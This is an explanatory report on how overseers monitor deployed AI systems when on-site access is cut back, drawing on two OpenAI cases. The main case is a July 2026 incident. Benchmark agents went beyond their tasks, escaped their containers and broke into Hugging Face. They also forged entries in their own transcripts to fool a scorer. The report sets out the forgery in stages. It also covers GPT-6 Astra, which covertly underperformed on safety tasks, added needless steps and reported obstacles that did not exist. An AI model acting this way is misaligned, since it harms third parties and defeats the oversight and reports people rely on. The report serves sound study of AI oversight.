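# Monitoring deployed AI systems when embedded staff and on-site access are reduced

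## Who oversees a deployed AI system, and what access they can lose

An AI system is deployed once people start using it for real work. The users may be the public, a single customer such as a bank or an intelligence agency, or the staff of the company that built it. Developers test their models beforehand, but tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, and users soon find others. Someone therefore has to monitor the system after launch, and this may be its developer, an outside evaluator, a customer or a public authority.

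Overseers watch for misuse and malfunction. Misuse is a person's harmful use of a system, such as persuading a chatbot to write code for a cyberattack. Malfunction is harmful or wrong behaviour that the user did not ask for. In a well-known case from July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and their developers had not intended this.

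Reviewing a model's output is not always enough to tell misuse from legitimate work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly uses a model from the developer Anthropic for offensive hacking (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*). The same intrusion code might be evidence of a crime at one customer and part of legitimate work at another.

Overseers learn a good deal by being present, where they can talk to staff, read files and test the model. Suppose the developer's engineers leave the customer's building, auditors stop visiting, and nobody outside can query the model, though it still serves its users. What anyone can still find out about its behavior depends partly on who is overseeing whom, because that determines who can cut off access.

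### A developer at a customer, and outsiders at a developer

In one arrangement, a developer monitors its own model inside a customer's systems. It may send forward-deployed engineers, employees who work at the customer's site to adapt and support the model. The customer decides who enters its building, who logs in to its network and which records leave it, and the developer decides whether and on what terms the customer gets the model.

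How much the developer can see from its own offices depends on how it supplies the model. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, distinguishes several types of release. If the developer hosts the model and customers reach it over the internet, the developer can monitor and restrict its use. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, it effectively can no longer withdraw the systems that others build on them. A model on a customer's own closed network falls in between, because the developer still has a contract but may see only what the customer sends back.

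Either party to a contract for an AI system can end it, and someone outside the contract can also restrict access. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic unless the company lifted its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

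In the other arrangement, outsiders monitor a developer. They may come from a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates the most capable ("frontier") models, or from a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company for a time, examining its models and safety practices. The developer being examined controls nearly everything in this arrangement. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce explains that its staff can request more access during their six-week stay, and "OpenAI decides whether we get it."

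The companies face some pressure, but it is weak. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code never specifies what "appropriate" means in practice.

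Outsiders depend on the company most for internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model it built, whether or not the public can use it too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) applies the term more narrowly, to systems that only the developer can use. It argues that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and that nobody can confidently judge their risks from public evidence. Internal use also involves no customers who could complain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were deployed internally.

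### What each kind of access supplies

An overseer can lose on-site staff, on-site audits, or direct access to the model. These losses can happen separately, and each removes a different kind of evidence.

People on site can pick up context and talk with staff. An engineer at a customer hears what the staff want the model for, so may know whether a piece of intrusion code was authorised. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says an embedded evaluator can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of such interviews, "They help you find your blind spots." A written questionnaire can miss these because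 it covers only what its author thought to ask.

An on-site audit is an examination carried out where people build or run the system, with access to records and staff. It is particularly useful for obtaining original records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) lists the important kinds, including code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the findings of the company's own tests. Without these records, an overseer often has to rely on a company statement, which is the company's formal written confirmation of a fact. Original records deserve more weight than company statements because a log or memo that existed before the auditor arrived is harder to tailor to the audit.

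Companies can share original records with reviewers who are off site. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company shared some existing internal materials without redactions, answered questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews. But Anthropic chose which materials to send, while an auditor on site can at least ask for related files that the company didn't select.

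For a deployed model, the most useful records are usually transcripts. A transcript is the stored record of one session. It contains the inputs, the outputs, the model's use of tools and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Transcripts help only if the company stores them and lets overseers read them, and coverage is the share of a system's use that meets both conditions. If a company stores 800 of every 1,000 sessions and lets overseers check 500 of those, coverage is 50 per cent, and half of the use remains unexamined even if overseers find no problems. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, treats gaps in a company's monitoring as a matter of its procedures as much as of its model, and testing the finished model will not reveal those gaps.

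Direct access lets an overseer test a model's behaviour on demand. The simplest form is black-box access, in which the overseer can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least this level of access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. An auditor with black-box access can also test situations that transcripts do not cover because no user has created them yet, and can repeat each test as often as necessary.

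The same paper goes too far in calling the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the auditor queries the exact model that is serving users now, with the same instructions, tools and safeguards, and if the model behaves no differently when it recognises a test. A model's surroundings can greatly affect its behaviour. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents over 100 times less prone to break into infrastructure when they worked within the setup that ChatGPT uses for the public. Auditors also do not always get to test the deployed version. Before the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had dealt with a problem in the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*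 (2026) objected that this left only OpenAI's word for the repair.

White-box access goes beyond asking a model questions and reading its answers. It lets an auditor inspect or modify the model's weights and internal computations. The auditor can then mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret its workings more thoroughly and fine-tune it, that is, train it further to see what it becomes capable of. Charnock and colleagues describe a grey-box level in between, at which an evaluator might see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words but could not change the model.

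Evaluators can do much of this work remotely. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also sent a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. An evaluator can examine a model closely this way and still know very little about how the company uses it.

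### Outside evaluators before 2026

Engineers who work on site at a customer can lose access they already have. Outside evaluators never had free access to a developer's offices, so for them "reduced" access more often means that they got less than they were promised.

Evaluators had limited access to begin with. When the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release, its staff could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that recent audits of the leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access.

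By November 2025 the terms had loosened somewhat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that outside evaluators by default received models that were intended for release or ready for production. For some safety questions, OpenAI also supplied early versions, models with fewer safeguards, or the raw chain of thought. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Its standard contract treated the outputs of unreleased models, and the evaluators' own work based on them, as confidential.

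Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators still often had only black-box access, limited and frequently unverifiable information about the model, and days rather than weeks to do the work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the evaluation also took place on the finished model shortly before its release, so it could catch little of what happened during internal deployment.

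The companies have some reason for caution. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, which are trade secrets. An evaluator with a version that refuses nothing could use it to plan a cyberattack. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, would solve most of these problems. That seems right for documents, but it is less settled for white-box access, because by their own account the privacy-preserving tools that might allow it safely are still too inefficient and cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

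### Pledges and agreements in 2026

The promises that people now measure access against are recent:

- **Spring.** Anthropic placed about half a dozen forward-deployed engineers at the NSA, according to a Financial Times report that TechSpot summarised.
- **September.** On the 12th, by the dating in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI vowed the same month to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House accord.
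- **October.** Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on the 15th.
- **November.** On the 16th OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company, on narrower terms than Altman's vow had implied.

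The access agreed in November was less than what was promised in September, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It was still more than OpenAI had allowed in the summer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had two days on site at first and six in all. Under the November agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside the company for four months.

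## What people on site can find out

After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they read, whom they asked and what they still could not tell. It is detailed enough to show which findings depended on being there.

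The incident happened during OpenAI's internal testing. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off the model's filters against cyber misuse for the tests.

### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into software through one specified security flaw. An agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", data hidden in the target. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw offered no way in. OpenAI states in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed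 with each other.

Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They could all reach Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages, and some found that they could create folders there whose names other agents could read. Agents began using the folder names as a message board, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

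Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the specified flaw. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. Instead they spent days on schemes to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

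### How the evidence grew over three visits

The investigators first visited OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, and returned on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. They could study the agents' logs only in the company's offices, according to The Indian Express. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to help read the logs.

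The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full contents of the board. The board arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records. OpenAI preferred to use the existing ones and have the report describe the gaps, because collecting the rest would take much longer. So on the second visit the investigators measured the gap by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and searching their transcripts, by then about 285, for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could identify the writer of only three of those.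 OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

The company then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. This time they could match 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and they estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

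The first selection was so thin because OpenAI staff had searched for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which favoured activity the company already knew about. The later set came from a plain search for the message board's address, so it also included agents that had done things nobody was looking for. The investigators could measure the gap only because they had a second record, the board itself, to compare with the transcripts. A remote reviewer given only the 285 transcripts could not have done this.

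### Findings that came from records

Most of what the investigators learned about the agents came from files. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment but continued anyway. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human found between three and six, none of which did so.

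The files also showed how the agents organised themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. For experiments likely to ruin the volunteers' own tasks, it had other agents recruit volunteers that had nearly used up their computing budgets. Interviews could hardly have revealed this, since no one at OpenAI was watching the board at the time.

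OpenAI could have sent the investigators these files or given them secure remote access, but it evidently had commercial reasons not to. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version, citing intellectual property.

Keeping the files on site made the report less reliable, because much of the writing happened elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues note several times that they were off site when they added an anecdote and could not confirm some detail. In one case, an agent had promised to sacrifice its own run for the group, and they could not check whether it did.

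### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Some of the records were false, although the investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had altered them. An agent acts on its computer through tool calls, or requests to run a command, and the transcript stores each command with its output. Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they looked for ways to fake these entries.

They did it in stages:

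- **Breaking out.** An agent first had to escape from its container, the compartment in which it worked, into the surrounding virtual machine. There it could interfere with the program that carried out its commands.
- **Adding a forged line.** On 9 July an agent published a method in which a background process waited for a command containing a chosen word, then put false text in front of the real output.
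- **Replacing the output.** Early on 11 July another agent found a way to suppress the real output altogether.
- **Replacing the command.** Later that morning agents learned to swap the command itself, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another.

In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause.

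At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set, contain forged entries like this. All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. In the cases they saw, when the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they considered the scorer and not human readers. The agents also tried to erase earlier entries from their transcripts, apparently without success.

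The investigators discovered the forgeries only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. The transcripts helped because they still showed the steps an agent took to set up a forgery, along with its reasoning, which the agents did not try to disguise. An overseer who receives commands and outputs without the reasoning would find such forgeries harder to detect.

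OpenAI's technical report states instead that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues describe, with examples, forged output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and their evidence of this forgery is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's statement might still be true if its graders and monitors read some other log, or if the company meant only attempts to rewrite earlier entries. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

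### Findings that came from asking

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They learned how the company had assembled the first transcripts, which they could not tell from the files. Several researchers also mentioned that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in certain settings, which might explain why they followed instructions from strangers on the board.

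The investigators made other findings by asking OpenAI for help. It looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which let them check their reconstructed timeline. It also supplied the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access to Artifactory, on 26 June. One of its researchers went through about 18.8 million further Artifactory entries with them to confirm that these contained no more messages.

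Less of this work required being in the building than one might expect. The investigators sent both of their detailed requests for fuller data between visits, and they could have held many of the interviews by video call. Being on site mainly made the work faster. Nine busy people made time at short notice, and the investigators could take a question about a strange file straight to someone who knew the system. The Indian Express quotes Cotra as saying that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. With a slower exchange of written questions, the investigators might have published before they understood this.

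Even so, OpenAI agreed to supply most of the fuller records only on 14 August, after the test had shown how much was missing.

### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. That left out the first message boards in May and the days up to 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded how well the company's safeguards worked and how well it responded. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.

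The investigators also could not query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not rerun it under other conditions. On some points they had only company statements, such as that the transcripts were unredacted and missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

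Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes caught late. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

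The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out. They also said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI help. Being on site doesn't solve this problem, because no team of three could read that much in six days.

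Not every stay is so short: METR has placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks.

Outsiders who depend on an invitation also have reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is relevant when weighing the report's praise for OpenAI's openness.

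### The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's employees had far more access than any visitor, and they still missed the attack while it was going on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as a record of several warnings that it missed and failed to act on. The report itself gives the sequence:

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
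- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4 and 5 July.** The agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out of service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it with some of the holes closed.
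- **7 July.** OpenAI restarted the cyber tests. Agents had a new message board running the next day.

The staff responded in July, but they treated the problem as a break-in to one service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point that the message board existed or why it mattered. Other people in the company knew about it.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after another automated alert led its staff to a store of stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The discovery depended on a security tool and on exchanging information with Hugging Face.

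OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after it knew what the attack looked like. Soon afterwards, there was a less conspicuous malfunction that was harder for its monitors to detect.

### A malfunction that staff noticed first

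People who use a model every day can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of GPT-6 Astra. According to the study, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed that Astra was adding unnecessary preliminary steps to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

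IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, dates the first observations of the abnormal behaviour to 20 August. One researcher had been using Astra to evaluate sabotage by AI models, and the project made no progress for days but moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

A stalled project proves little by itself, because research stalls for many reasons. OpenAI therefore built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. In each pair, one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

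Open refusals explain only a little of the gap. It was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra's reasoning included an explicit intention to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the most likely explanation, though it can't rule out motives missing from the model's written reasoning.

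Once the researchers had reported the behaviour, OpenAI could also look for it in its usage records. Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to hold back help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety-related tasks, compared with 0.11 per cent of ordinary capabilities work. Those figures count only the cases where the model wrote the decision down. A reviewer with the same records but no complaint from staff would have had to find a handful of odd sessions among many hundreds of normal ones, and in most of the affected sessions it would have looked as if the model was really struggling with the task.

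The researchers noticed because they knew roughly how far along the work should have been and could try a different model. People gain that knowledge by working with the system, wherever they are. A customer's engineers could notice the same thing, and a developer that had withdrawn its own staff could still find out if those engineers had someone to tell and a reason to do so.

"Presence" here means working on the premises rather than having remote access or a telephone line. The two OpenAI cases suggest the following division.

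| Kind of evidence | Does it need presence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and messages between agents | No | They are files. OpenAI kept them in its offices by choice. |
| How much of the activity the records cover | No, but it needs a second record | The investigators found the gap by tracing messages from the board to the transcripts. |
| Forged entries in transcripts | No, but it helps to have the model's reasoning | The preparations for a forgery and the reasoning behind it stayed in the transcripts. |
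| How staff selected the records | No, but someone must answer questions | The files did not show this. OpenAI's researchers explained it. |
| Things staff have noticed but not reported | Often | An outsider who doesn't know of them can't request them, and they tend to come up in conversation. |
| A decline in the quality of a model's work | No, but it needs regular use | Users know how far a task should have got. Monitors mostly missed the decline in Astra's work. |
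| Why staff did not act on a warning | Partly | Alerts and logs can travel. The reasons for a decision may exist only in people's memories. |
| How the model behaves under new conditions | No | Remote access is enough if the developer grants it. For the main model in the attack, nobody had access. |

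## The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI companies

An AI company can give outside evaluators a desk and a laptop and still keep them from answering important questions, because the contract determines what they examine, how long they stay, what they may read, whom they may interview and what they may publish. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated such terms in the autumn of 2026, after their chief executives promised evaluators employee-like access.

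### The September pledges

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the jobs Dario Amodei gave embedded evaluators in his essay of 12 September. They would check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They would also look at how the company trains its models, as well as at the finished product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access was to be permanent.

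Altman promised the same access at OpenAI in response to the essay, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Reuters reports that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

It is fairly easy to hold a company to these promises because most people know what an employee can do. Someone on a safety team can ask a colleague a question without permission, follow the internal discussion, and find out if the answer later changes.

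### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a different job for each of four organisations. The table adds details from the evaluators themselves. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Stay | What it receives | What it may publish |
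|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's attempts at tasks and of monitoring records, all from that run | Its assessment, after redaction |
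| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Its assessment, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Model internals, which it studies with its own software | Some findings; it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

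Apollo Research has the broadest task. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

Of the jobs on Amodei's list, the agreements deal mostly with alignment. Zvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example, but its request was not granted. OpenAI says it is exploring later assessments of its compliance and culture. It links the programme to the White House accord but does not mention Altman's pledge.

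### Scope, time and records

METR will study a single OpenAI training run and may set its own priorities within it. Finding no problems there would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other runs or about agents working elsewhere in the company. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Transluce can assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it will not receive information on how the results affect release decisions until a second stay of about eight weeks, which both sides intend for early 2027.

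A short stay makes it hard to tell whether a problem lasts or whether the company carries out a promised repair. The agents' last messages in July came about seven weeks after the first message board that OpenAI's staff noticed, so an evaluator with six weeks would have missed one or the other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse once those assumptions no longer hold.

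OpenAI's terms also refer to "selected" material. Evaluators who see only what the company selects can describe that material, but they can't tell how common the same behaviour is in the rest. The Hugging Face investigators had this problem with OpenAI's first selection of transcripts. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Where direct access might expose a model's weights or architecture, OpenAI may instead have one of its own researchers run the analysis with the evaluator. The evaluator then gets a result, but has to trust OpenAI that the analysis was run correctly and on the right model.

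According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, although Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when they really matter.

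METR understandably has no access to customer data, so it cannot check for itself what customers do with Anthropic's models. OpenAI's first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use. So neither company has yet given an outsider the access needed to find misuse by the public or by a customer such as the NSA.

### Staff and internal messages

OpenAI decides which employees may speak to evaluators and gives them guidance on doing so, though evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention researchers only for Apollo Research and Transluce. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Evaluators can therefore learn what approved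 staff think but have little chance of hearing other employees' concerns in confidence.

None of the four can read the messages OpenAI's staff send each other on Slack. Without them, an evaluator will struggle to establish who knew about a problem and when, because interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Old messages could show, for example, why the leaders responsible for incidents had not heard about the agents' message boards by July.

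According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

OpenAI's staff have had a particular reason to be cautious since about the beginning of October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it told him this orally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

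Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies this. The researchers said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave the Associated Press no further details for *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which the company said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

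Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing which information OpenAI means. The company may have had good reasons that it can't disclose without making the breach worse. But a researcher who watched colleagues lose their jobs, and who doesn't know exactly what they did, will probably tell evaluators less. Wang made the same point when she warned that others "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI's list of approved staff might help the people on it, who know they have permission, but it doesn't help an employee who has noticed a possible problem and isn't on the list.

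In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, and the company said it agreed. Korbak and Balesni had both feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to drop METR, but it did not.

### Redaction and the right to publish

As late as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared.

Reuters, citing people who knew of the talks, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said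 it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic has since turned this distinction between old and new partners into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the third, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks are excessive, without revealing the redacted material.

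Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are somewhat weaker. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Interviews are off the record, so Apollo Research can publish a fact it learned in one only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a company statement. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may disclose that OpenAI declined.

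After redaction, the evaluator still knows the answer, but readers can no longer check it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted draft of its own risk report. This was sensible, because it let METR see what the public would not.

Transluce works under stricter terms. It cannot tell the public what it finds about models that only OpenAI uses, including whether they behave worse than the models OpenAI sells. OpenAI did not plan to release the model behind most of the July attack.

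OpenAI may also request a delay while it fixes a dangerous problem, as is normal in computer security. Disagreements go first to its Safety Advisory Group and executives, who have a fixed time to settle them, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee receives unredacted reports and can talk to evaluators in private. That is a useful check on management, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

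### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

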